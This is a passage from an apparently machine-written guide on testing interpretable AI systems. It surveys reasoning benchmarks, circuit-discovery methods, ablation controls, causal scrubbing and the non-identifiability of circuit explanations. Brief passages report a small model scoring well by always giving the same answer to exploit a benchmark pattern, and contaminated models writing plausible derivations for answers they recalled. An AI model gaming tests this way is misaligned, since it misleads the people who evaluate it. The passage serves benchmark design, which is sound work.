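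Yan and colleagues converted all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, into sparse approximations. The converted model had a prediction error of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they adjusted the remaining weights. A sparse model they trained from scratch, with about as many non-zero weights, had an error of 3.45. Training from scratch used 2.884 billion tokens of text, about 140 times as many as the 20.6 million used for the conversion.

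The converted model's circuits were necessary for all four tasks tested. In the model trained from scratch, ablating the circuit barely changed performance on two of the tasks, or even improved it. This suggests that sparse training doesn't guarantee meaningful circuits, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's networks, because only about 68% of the from-scratch model's weights were zero, its training didn't limit how many nodes could be active, and Yan and colleagues found the circuits by a different method.

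Converting a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger language model, again produced circuits with fewer connections than the competing methods did. This shows that the conversion works on large matrices, but the rest of the model remains opaque. Even converting every matrix gives a trace that is exact for the converted model but not for the original.

The simplest way to get a network with few connections would be to train it normally and then delete most of its weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on image classifiers. Deleting weights made the network more modular, meaning that its weights divided more cleanly into groups with few links between them. The paper's measure of modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights deleted, and to 1.03 with 90% deleted.

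But the circuits did not become simpler. Zhang extracted one for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", using a method that limits the rescaling problem found in the replication. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original network and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned ones. The network has 74,160 nodes, so an average circuit has about 11,000, too many for anyone to read. The pruned circuits contained fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

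Poorly chosen circuits probably don't explain this result. In a network with 70% of its weights deleted and no retraining, Zhang restored the deleted weights that belonged to a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the predictions for that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore seem to capture much of what the predictions for each class depend on.

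Zhang removed weights only after the networks had finished training, so these results don't count against OpenAI's method. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around a few connections if it has to do so during training, but that deleting connections later leaves the old organisation in place. Training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation.

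## Benchmarks that grade the reasoning as well as the answer

A benchmark is a shared set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Most AI benchmarks score only the final answer, so a system can do well even if its trace is full of mistakes. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that language models often reach the correct answer to olympiad maths problems through flawed reasoning.

A benchmark for a traceable system should have five features:

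- Reference steps or a known mechanism. Someone has to know what a correct trace looks like, or have a program that can check one.
- Control over difficulty. If builders can vary the number of steps, they can find the point where the system starts to fail.
- Fresh test items. A language model may have seen published items during training.
- Cases the system should refuse. Otherwise the benchmark rewards a system that always guesses.
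- Separate scores for answers and traces.

The most demanding score for traces is whole-trace accuracy, the share of answered cases in which the answer and every step are correct. It can be far below the score for answers, as in these invented results for the kinship system:

| Question | Answer | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | Right | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Right | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | Right | 3 of 3 |
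| 5 | Right | 4 of 5 |
| 6 | Refused | None |

The system answered five of the six questions and got all five right. It also got 16 of the 19 steps (84%) right. But only two of the five traces had no mistakes, so its whole-trace accuracy is 40%. The mistake in question 2 could be that the system read "brother" as "sister", as in the earlier example.

An average over steps looks better than whole-trace accuracy because one mistake in a long trace hardly affects it.

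### Stepwise deduction

In the benchmarks closest to the kinship system, a model gets a few facts and rules in English and must work out what follows from them. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) extended an earlier collection of such puzzles. One puzzle includes the facts that Charlie is blue and big, and rules such as "Kind people are young". The question is whether Charlie is quiet. The proof needs three rules: blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are big and young are quiet.

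The main datasets have 100,000 questions each and vary the number of inferences from zero to five. One version counts anything that doesn't follow from the text as false. Another uses "Unknown" as the correct answer in those cases, so it better suits systems that should refuse to answer when the text doesn't settle the question.

Tafjord and colleagues compared their model, ProofWriter, with an earlier system called PRover. On questions that needed five inferences, both systems got 99.3% of the answers right, but 86.4% of ProofWriter's proofs were correct, compared with 65.1% of PRover's. A proof counted as correct only if it matched a reference proof exactly, although the comparison ignored intermediate conclusions because PRover didn't produce any.

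Even a perfect proof score doesn't show that a system used the proof to reach its answer. Tafjord and colleagues built two versions of ProofWriter that scored almost the same. The first makes one inference at a time and adds each conclusion to the facts. The second writes the answer and then the whole proof, so the written proof can't have influenced the answer.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which is better at showing what kind of mistake a model makes. In a typical item, the model reads that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are not herbivorous, then judges whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The generator can replace cats with made-up categories, so that a model can't answer using facts about animals from its training. It also adds distracting sentences to prevent easy guesses.

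A program translates each sentence of the model's chain of thought into logic and checks whether it follows from earlier ones. It also identifies steps that skip an inference and valid steps that lead away from the answer. Saparov and He found that GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT were good at single steps but often chose the wrong one when several were possible.

PrOntoQA's strictest score is still more lenient than whole-trace accuracy. It accepts a proof if a chain of correct steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if the text contains an invalid step elsewhere. PrOntoQA also uses only one rule of inference, so it provides little evidence about systems that need several. The ProofWriter and PrOntoQA results show how far answer and proof scores can differ, but they come from models that are several generations old, so they don't show how well current models do.

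The reasoning in EntailmentBank is less artificial. Three trained annotators wrote its 1,840 trees, each connecting school science facts to the answer to a question (*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, 2021). The easiest task supplies exactly the facts needed. According to *METGEN* (2022), a harder one adds 15 to 20 distracting facts, and the hardest makes the system find the facts in a large collection. A step counts as valid if a person would typically infer it. This is a reasonable standard for everyday reasoning, but no simple program can check it.

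Zhong and colleagues' VeryTrace struggled on CLUTRR, the benchmark most similar to the kinship system's task. In *CLUTRR* (2019), a program generates a family tree, chooses a relation to ask about, finds a chain of facts that implies it and turns those facts into a short story. Each chain has 2 to 10 relations. Systems train on short chains, and the test also includes longer ones. The usual score covers only the final relation, but builders can grade the steps too because the chain is known.

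The hard part is mostly reading the stories. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) gave a specially designed network component the family relations directly instead of the text. The component got every story with five or more relations right and missed only nine shorter ones. When it worked from the text, it raised the accuracy of a language model with seven billion parameters from 33.3% to 64.6%. The paper acknowledges that frontier reasoning models and a system combining GPT-4o with hand-written rules do better.

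*PBEBench* (2025) found that reasoning models generally beat other open models on CLUTRR, but the two gpt-oss models did best at medium reasoning effort. At higher effort, they more often failed to finish their chain of thought and gave no answer. Counting missing answers as wrong makes this problem look the same as bad reasoning, which is another reason to report the answer rate.

### Following a machine and explaining it

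*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can explain an outcome as well as predict it. Each item describes a machine that moves between states according to its inputs. In one illustration, a bot manages changes to a program's code. On the first day, the bot moves a change to the review stage because the change has passed its tests and a reviewer has approved it, and both inputs are necessary. On the second day, the bot can do only one thing from that stage, so neither input matters.

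One task is to write out every state and output, and the other is to name the inputs that were necessary for an output. Software computes the correct answers exactly. The table shows results for four of the six model configurations tested. Its last column leaves out steps where no input was necessary.

| Model | Simulation, steps correct (%) | Simulation, whole run correct (%) | Necessary inputs, steps correct (%) |
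|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 77.8 | 77.4 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 21.0 |

DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning version of V3.2 got similar shares of steps right, but V3.2 produced more than twice as many flawless runs. V3 made scattered mistakes, while V3.2 mostly got a run either entirely right or entirely wrong. Responses the scoring program couldn't read also counted as entirely wrong.

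The low scores in the last column are a reason to be cautious about asking a language model why something happened. Models mostly erred by naming too many inputs. When Holzer and colleagues hid three quarters of each machine's transitions, the score of the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 79.5% to 31.8% on simulation, but only from 24.4% to 21.0% on necessary inputs. They conclude that the model had not been using the machine's description to work out causes. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that their explanations were faithful.

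Other benchmarks test whether a model can check someone else's reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses 300 proofs, half of them faulty, and the model must report the first error in each faulty one. The first error is much harder to guess than whether the proof is valid. PRMBench, used in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), tests whether models can spot redundant steps, invalid steps and missing conditions. Such benchmarks are useful to builders who must use a language model to check reasoning because no ordinary program can.

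### Networks with known or contested mechanisms

Builders tracing a neural network need to know whether their method finds the right circuit. The simplest test uses a network whose circuit is already known, such as one that Tracr compiled from a program. But compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinary networks. For 85 of them, the circuit came from a Tracr program. The researchers copied internal values from one input's run into another's, in both the program and the network, and trained the network's output to change as the program's did. They also copied values between runs in parts of the network outside the circuit and penalised any effect on the output.

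Each item in this benchmark is a network, and a method has to find the connections in its circuit. The score is the chance that the method ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, a method that tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than most of its competitors on the 16 main networks. Earlier comparisons, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and one of these competitors.

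Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so success on these networks doesn't guarantee success on a language model. The known circuits may also be imperfect. Gupta and colleagues found that setting the parts outside the circuits to average values had no effect, but setting them to zero did. They note, however, that setting values to zero is widely considered unreliable.

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore score a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on tasks such as arithmetic and school science questions. They define its faithfulness as

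(circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is the gap between the logit for the correct answer and the logit for the answer to an altered question. In the "empty" network, every part has its value from the altered question. If the gap is 0 for the empty network, 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. One of the main scores measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across circuits of ten sizes, so 0 is best.

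On a well-studied task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name, one of the best methods scored 0.03 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits (lower is better). On the harder science questions, the best score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. A 2025 competition based on the benchmark produced improvements. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked well, as did ignoring parts of the model whose importance was unstable.

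As the replication of OpenAI's work showed, a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the one the network uses. One method, which tests each connection separately, had the best score on GPT-2 Small, 0.02. But on an InterpBench network with a known circuit, it ranked true connections above false ones only 28% of the time, worse than guessing. This result comes from only one network, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples. The result is still a good reason to test methods on known circuits as well.

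The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If researchers replace this variable with the carried 0 from 30 + 47, a model that carries digits should answer 32 instead of 42. The best-performing method overall found a place where such replacements produced the expected answer 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. The other replacements may have failed because the method missed the variable or because the models don't add this way, and the score can't distinguish the two. The score also covers only questions the model answers correctly, so it can't show why a model makes mistakes.

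### Concepts and reasoning shortcuts

Testing a model's concepts requires labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. Builders of concept bottlenecks often use CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs labelled with species and visible features. They can score species and features separately, but the benchmark includes no logical rules, and its scores alone don't reveal leakage.

CLEVR is a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions about them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) points out that models usually train on CLEVR with every concept labelled, which hides whether they would have learned the wrong concepts without those labels.

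Their own suite, rsbench, uses tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 1) for three of these tasks, averaged over ten training runs. DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, trained only on answers, while the concept bottleneck also received a limited number of concept labels.

| Task | DeepProbLog, answers | DeepProbLog, concepts | Concept bottleneck, answers | Concept bottleneck, concepts |
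|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Matching patterns of shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Choosing safe actions in simulated traffic | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

DeepProbLog predicted the sums well but misread nearly all the digits. Concept labels improved concept recognition, but the concept bottleneck model's answers were much worse on the harder tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the model's final layer, which can only compute a weighted sum of the concepts.

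They also tested the danger described earlier, in which a new rule lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light. DeepProbLog's score for answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62. A method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) learned significantly better concepts from very few labels, on rsbench's digits and shapes and on real traffic images, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

Like the algorithm by Takemura and colleagues, rsbench can check a task for shortcuts before training. When the task is to decide whether an odd number of three digits are 1s, 24 ways of reading the digits, including the intended one, fit a complete training set, and 192 fit a single example.

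### Program induction

In program induction, a system sees examples and has to find the rule that produced them. The best-known benchmark of this kind is ARC-AGI. (It is unrelated to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, also known as ARC, which is the source of the school science questions in EntailmentBank and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.) Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

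A short program can serve as the trace of a solution, because anyone can read it and run it on the example pairs to check whether it reproduces them. But ARC-AGI scores only the output grid, so an answer from a neural network gets the same credit as one from a readable program. Holzer and colleagues place ARC-AGI among benchmarks whose puzzles are flexible but whose reasoning nobody can verify. Opaque frontier models now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, so a high score is not evidence that a system is traceable.

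A correct grid doesn't prove that a program contains the right rule either. Suppose every example grid is ten columns wide and a red square moves from column 4 to column 10. The rule might be "move six columns to the right" or "move to the right-hand edge". A program using either rule will pass if the test grid has the same width and the square starts in the same column, but only one will pass if the grid is wider.

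Builders can test for this by writing their own rules and generating many different grids from each. SLR-Bench does something similar for logical rules. *PBEBench* reports that SLR-Bench automatically generates each problem with a hidden rule and a program that checks answers.

### How benchmarks mislead

A correct trace may differ from the reference. Some ProofWriter questions have more than 3,000 possible proofs. ProofWriter stores all of them, but a benchmark that stores only one will mark other valid proofs wrong. Builders can avoid this problem by checking whether each step follows instead of comparing whole traces. Sometimes accepting alternatives barely affects scores. When Holzer and colleagues accepted every valid set of necessary inputs in TempoBench, the median score didn't change, and no score moved by more than 2.6 percentage points.

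Generated items also tend to follow patterns that a system can exploit. In many TempoBench steps, no input is necessary. A small Llama model learned to answer "no constraints" every time, which got it 78.2% of all steps right on this task but 0% of the steps where an input mattered. The best frontier model got 79.2% of all steps right, so the overall score barely distinguishes the two models.

Regular wording is another pattern. ProofWriter's main questions use sentence templates, so Tafjord and colleagues also tested on 40,000 questions with wording that people had paraphrased. Holzer and colleagues rewrote one TempoBench task as a story, and accuracy fell from seven out of eight to three. The test is tiny, but it suggests success with formal notation may not carry over to ordinary language.

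Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies, appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer and write a plausible derivation. Generators help because they can produce new items after training ends. A hidden test set also helps, and the one in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark contains names that don't appear in the public data. New names alone are weak protection if everything else about the items stays the same.

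Reference answers can be wrong too. CLUTRR's own rules give two different relations for each of the nine stories that the component in *Attention at Absolute Zero* missed. The rules, listed in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022), also treat a spouse's child as a person's own child. That is false for stepchildren, so a careful system could lose points for not making that inference. Formal proofs have the opposite problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* notes that models often write proofs that break the stated restrictions but are arguably correct in spirit.

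The hardest mistake to notice is choosing a benchmark because the system's rules already fit it. Anyone can copy CLUTRR's list of rules into a logic engine, which will combine the relations almost perfectly. The score will still measure how well the system translates the stories, but not whether the rules are right for real families.

### Choosing a benchmark

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. The examples apply it to the kinship system.

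1. Write the declared domain and the list of allowed steps before looking at any benchmark. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust them to the items.
2. Read a random sample of items and count how many belong to the declared domain. CLUTRR uses twenty relations, including in-laws, and some of its stories need more than five facts. The kinship system should refuse many of them, so its builders should report the share it can handle or generate stories with only its twelve relation words.
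3. Work out some of the reference answers and steps by hand. If two people disagree about an item, find out whether the item or the rule is at fault.
4. Decide how to grade the trace. The kinship checker can test each inference, but someone also has to compare every translated fact with its sentence.
5. Try to get a good score by cheating. A program that ignores the story and always answers with the most common relation should do badly. If it does well, the items are too predictable.
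6. Add questions the system should refuse. CLUTRR always asks about two people connected by a chain of relations, so the builders could delete one link and check that the system no longer answers.
7. Freeze the system, then generate new items and have people who don't know its rules write some of the stories. Template sentences would make the translation too easy.
8. Report the answer rate, the accuracy of the answers, and whole-trace accuracy separately for each number of steps. A single average could hide a system that handles two-step questions perfectly and fails on most questions with five.

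## Stating claims that a test could refute

Claims about how a traceable system works are often so vague that no result could count against them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too little on hypotheses an experiment could prove wrong. One of their examples is a neuron that seemed to register whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated it, the network still detected sentiment almost as well.

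Leavitt and Morcos improve one hypothesis in stages. The first version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where a DNN is a deep neural network and a feature-selective neuron responds mainly to one thing, such as curves. Nobody could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, and the next predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy. The strong version predicts that ablating a curve-selective neuron will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks represent curves across many neurons. If the rival hypothesis is right, ablating a combination of neurons should do more damage than ablating single ones.

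Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interventions on a network come closer to this standard than heatmaps do, but still often fall short. Changing one internal feature may affect several behaviours, or have different effects on similar inputs. They cite a feature linked to refusing requests, which researchers had found using chat conversations but which did not generalise to ordinary web text.

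### Five parts of a claim

A claim about a system is much easier to test if it has five parts: a declared domain, a mechanism, a prediction, a test and a result that would refute it. Take the vague claim that the bird classifier described earlier "recognises robins by their beaks". With invented numbers, its builders could rewrite it like this:

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Declared domain | Daylight photographs of one robin or one male bullfinch, with the beak visible |
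| Mechanism | The network sets the "thin beak" value from the shape of the beak, and that value adds to the robin's score |
| Prediction | Giving a robin a bullfinch's beak lowers "thin beak" by at least 0.5, while an equally large edit to the tail changes it by less than 0.1 |
| Test | Someone who hasn't seen the model edits 200 new photographs of robins in both ways |
| Refuting result | The prediction fails for more than 10 of the 200 photographs |

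The test includes the tail edit because the network might react to any sign of editing. The builders also need to choose the numbers before they run the test. If 25 photographs failed and the builders had not set a limit, they could easily decide that 25 was acceptable or that the failures were bad photographs.

### What is true by construction

Part of the bird claim needs no evidence. The classifier multiplies the "thin beak" value by 3 for robins and by −2 for bullfinches, so if that value falls by 0.5 and the other concepts stay the same, the robin's score falls by 1.5 and the bullfinch's rises by 1. A test of this arithmetic could only reveal a bug. Evidence is needed to show that the value responds to beaks and that it does so in new photographs.

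Builders can easily blur this distinction when a model's contributions add up exactly to its output, as Steerling-8B's do. The exact sum is not evidence that the parts are labeled correctly, because it would hold under any labels. The same output can also be split into parts that sum exactly in many different ways.

Suppose a model's final list of numbers is (3, 1) and it adds the two to get a logit of 4. Here are two ways to split the list:

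- (3, 0) + (0, 1), which contribute 3 and 1 to the logit
- (2, 2) + (1, −1), which contribute 4 and 0

Someone who labels the parts "football" and "law" would credit law with a quarter of the logit under one split and with nothing under the other. Both splits correctly predict the effect of an intervention, which Steerling-8B's developers call agreement. Removing (3, 0) lowers the logit by 3, and removing (2, 2) lowers it by 4. To choose between the labels, someone has to check in new texts which part responds to football and which to law.

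A decomposition can also get the order of the reasoning wrong. Cross-layer transcoders are substitute components that researchers train to imitate parts of a network so that they can trace its circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested them on a toy network with a known mechanism. The transcoders could replace several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that matched the network's behaviour. Common penalties for using too many parts encouraged this error. If the same thing happened with a kinship question, a chain of inferences would look like a few independent clues.

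### Replaying, editing and deleting steps

The simplest test is to replay the trace. In the kinship system, anyone can load the stored facts, apply the listed rules in order and compare the result with the recorded answer. A mismatch shows that the log is incomplete or that something outside it affected the answer. But a replay repeats any mistake in the rules, and if it starts from the stored facts, it can't reveal that a sentence was mistranslated into them.

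Editing a step is more informative if the tester writes down the expected result first. If the tester changes the stored fact *mother(Ann, Ben)* to *father(Ann, Ben)*, the system should answer that Ann is Cara's father. The edit has to change the data the program reads, because changing only the copy on the user's screen would leave the answer the same and prove nothing.

Deleting a step tests whether the answer needed it, but in a neural network the result can depend on the method. Noising disrupts one part of a normal run, while denoising disrupts the whole run and restores one part. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that each can miss most of a circuit. If a behaviour needs two parts together, noising finds both, but denoising misses them because restoring only one doesn't repair the behaviour. If either part is enough, denoising finds both, but noising misses them because the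 other part takes over when one is disrupted. Testers who don't know how the parts combine should use both methods.

Parts can also cancel each other out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a tiny network with the output *a* − *b* + *c*, in which all three parts equal the input whenever the input is between 0 and 1. With an input of 1, switching parts off has these effects:

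| Switched off | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| *a* | 0 |
| *b* | 2 |
| *c* | 0 |
| *a* and *b* | 1 |

Deleting one part at a time makes all three look essential, even though *c* alone gives the right output.

### Random and adversarial ablation

The same cancellation can make a circuit look better than it is. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. In a large network, a search can pick a circuit for which the damage from switching off the other parts happens to cancel out. A researcher commenting on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, the replication of OpenAI's sparse networks described earlier, warned that this makes it possible to get almost any result with very few nodes.

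He recommended switching off random subsets of the parts outside the circuit instead. If those parts don't matter, no subset should make a difference. In the tiny network, the claim that *a* and *b* are irrelevant would fail as soon as a random subset included only one of them. A stricter method uses an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging subset.

Random subsets may miss a rare harmful combination, but an adversary that can choose a different subset for every input can break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise. The commenter's team therefore makes the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. A failure also needs interpreting, because in the tiny network *a* and *b* always cancel during normal operation, and someone who only wants to know what determines the output could reasonably ignore them.

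### Causal scrubbing

Zeroing a part, or fixing it at its average, puts the network into a state it might never reach by itself. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, avoids this by replacing the part's value with one from the network's run on another input. It treats a hypothesis as a list of replacements that should make no difference, then makes them all at once.

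Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to output whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing relevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works roughly like this:

1. Replace A's value with its value on another input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
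2. Replace B's value with its value on an input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. Replace C's value with its value on any input at all.
4. Let D compute its result from these borrowed values, and record the output.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

The full procedure also works backward through the network, replacing the inputs to A and B in the same way. If A does use the third number, the swaps will scramble that information and performance should fall.

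Redwood tested hypotheses about a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. It scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. A hypothesis that explained how two of the important attention heads work scored 88%, one that explained a third head scored 84%, and one that explained all three scored 72%. The score normally falls as a hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific claim permits more replacements.

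In another experiment, a simple explanation of how a network continues repeated patterns recovered only 35% of the network's performance. The researchers then revised the explanation to let information flow along more routes, which raised the score to 86%. This is a good way to improve a hypothesis, but one adjusted to raise its score needs a new test with a threshold set in advance.

Causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. If the dataset's numbers were odd whenever they were greater than 3 and even otherwise, a hypothesis that A checks whether numbers are odd would pass even if A actually checks whether they are greater than 3. Causal scrubbing can also overrate an explanation that leaves out a part that suppresses another part. And it can test only swaps for which the dataset contains a suitable input.

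Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later called the method the most reasonable way to measure how much of a behaviour someone has explained. But he said the team gave up interpretability research partly because of its results, and that he knew of no very faithful explanation of any network larger than a toy model. He would rather judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. That is sensible for someone trying to catch a misbehaving model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a trace is true.

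### Controls that should find nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Simple correlations and a probe both found apparent signs of sentiment in its response to 300 sentences from film reviews. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its internal numbers still depended on the words in each sentence, so the probe could use them to predict sentiment.

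Running a method on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, its explanation of the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned. Leavitt and Morcos describe how several popular methods for highlighting the important pixels in a picture failed this test. The methods produced nearly the same highlights after researchers reset the network's weights to random values. Some of the highlights also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

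Other controls change the task or the explanation. The replication of OpenAI's work ran pruning on a nonsense task, where it shouldn't have found a good circuit but did. *MechRL* (2026) compares each circuit with a random one of the same size to check whether the choice of connections matters, not just their number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that passing these controls is a low bar. For example, a neuron labelled "prepositions" might respond to very different words before and after training, and the label could still be wrong.

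### Generated cases and changed prompts

In property-based testing, builders state something that should be true for every input, and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception. Gilda and Gilda (2026) tested a system that keeps a reliability score for each step in a language model's reasoning, described in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*. They checked 100 properties and ran 16 more tests with random inputs, generating more than 100,000 cases in total. One property is that changing a premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it, and another is that a conclusion is never more reliable than its weakest premise.

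The paper also proves that these properties hold whenever a conclusion gets the lowest score among its premises, so the generated cases mainly check for bugs in the code. The cases don't show that the scores are right or that the language model reasons in the recorded steps.

For the kinship system, a good property to test is that replacing a name throughout the text and question changes only that name in the answer. This would catch a translator that treats "Ann" differently from "Zoe". But a system that refused every question would also pass, so the answer rate matters here as well. A generator also covers only the cases its author thought of, so if it never produces hyphenated names, the test won't show how the system handles them.

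Testers can change the prompt even when a model writes no readable steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied models that pass lists of numbers back to themselves instead of writing a chain of thought. They first checked whether the models needed these hidden steps by skipping them. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers almost always stayed the same, so there was little point in interpreting the steps. Earlier work had suggested that one of these models used the steps to search several paths at once.

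The models did need the hidden steps for school maths problems. In one, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. If a hidden step seems to hold 40, a natural guess is that it represents 5 × 8. To test this kind of guess, the researchers changed a number in the problem and checked whether the hidden step changed to match. With 9 sudokus instead of 8, for example, the step should hold 45.

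They made three such changes for each step. For one model based on GPT-2 Small, they could verify a complete set of steps for 93% of the correct answers if at least one of the three changes had to work, 84% if at least two did, and 67% if all three did. These figures come from a subset of problems chosen to suit the method. The large differences between them are another reason to choose a threshold beforehand.

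Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched the hidden steps for known solutions and found one for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with five chances each time, so the method doesn't find solutions everywhere. The researchers don't claim that the models use the steps they found. A hidden step could hold 45 while the model works out the answer some other way.

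Another control is to test whether an explanation helps anyone predict what a model will do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Such tools may therefore add nothing to what a careful reader could already guess from the transcript.

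### Incompatible explanations can all pass

Even if an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

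One network with only six hidden neurons computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that gave perfect answers on their own, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

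The rival explanations can describe quite different steps that always lead to the same answers. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then accept either case.

The problem got worse as the networks grew, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem. These results come from toy networks and may not carry over to language models, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask why the problem would disappear at a larger scale.

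In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each was right 100% of the time with the rest of the network set to zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally contains many mechanisms for the same task, but their results leave this uncertain. When they removed one circuit and kept everything else, including all but 96 of a second circuit's connections, accuracy was 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The second circuit must therefore either need the 96 connections it shares with the first or work only when the rest of the network is inactive. In the second case, the search may have created a mechanism that the full model doesn't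 use.

Other findings make it hard to treat any one circuit as the explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples used in a search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which weighs against some researchers' suggestion that circuits which look different may carry out the same computation. Choosing the circuit with the best faithfulness score isn't reliable either, because *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the score can favour a circuit that behaves worse on new examples than another of the same size.

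One response is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model well enough. That may satisfy an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour, but it is not enough for a trace, because someone who disputes a decision needs to know which steps produced it, not just one of 85 explanations that fit. Systems that are interpretable by construction largely avoid this problem because the program records its steps, so nobody has to infer them. They still face it wherever they rely on an opaque network, as the kinship system does to translate sentences.

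### Two claims about the kinship system

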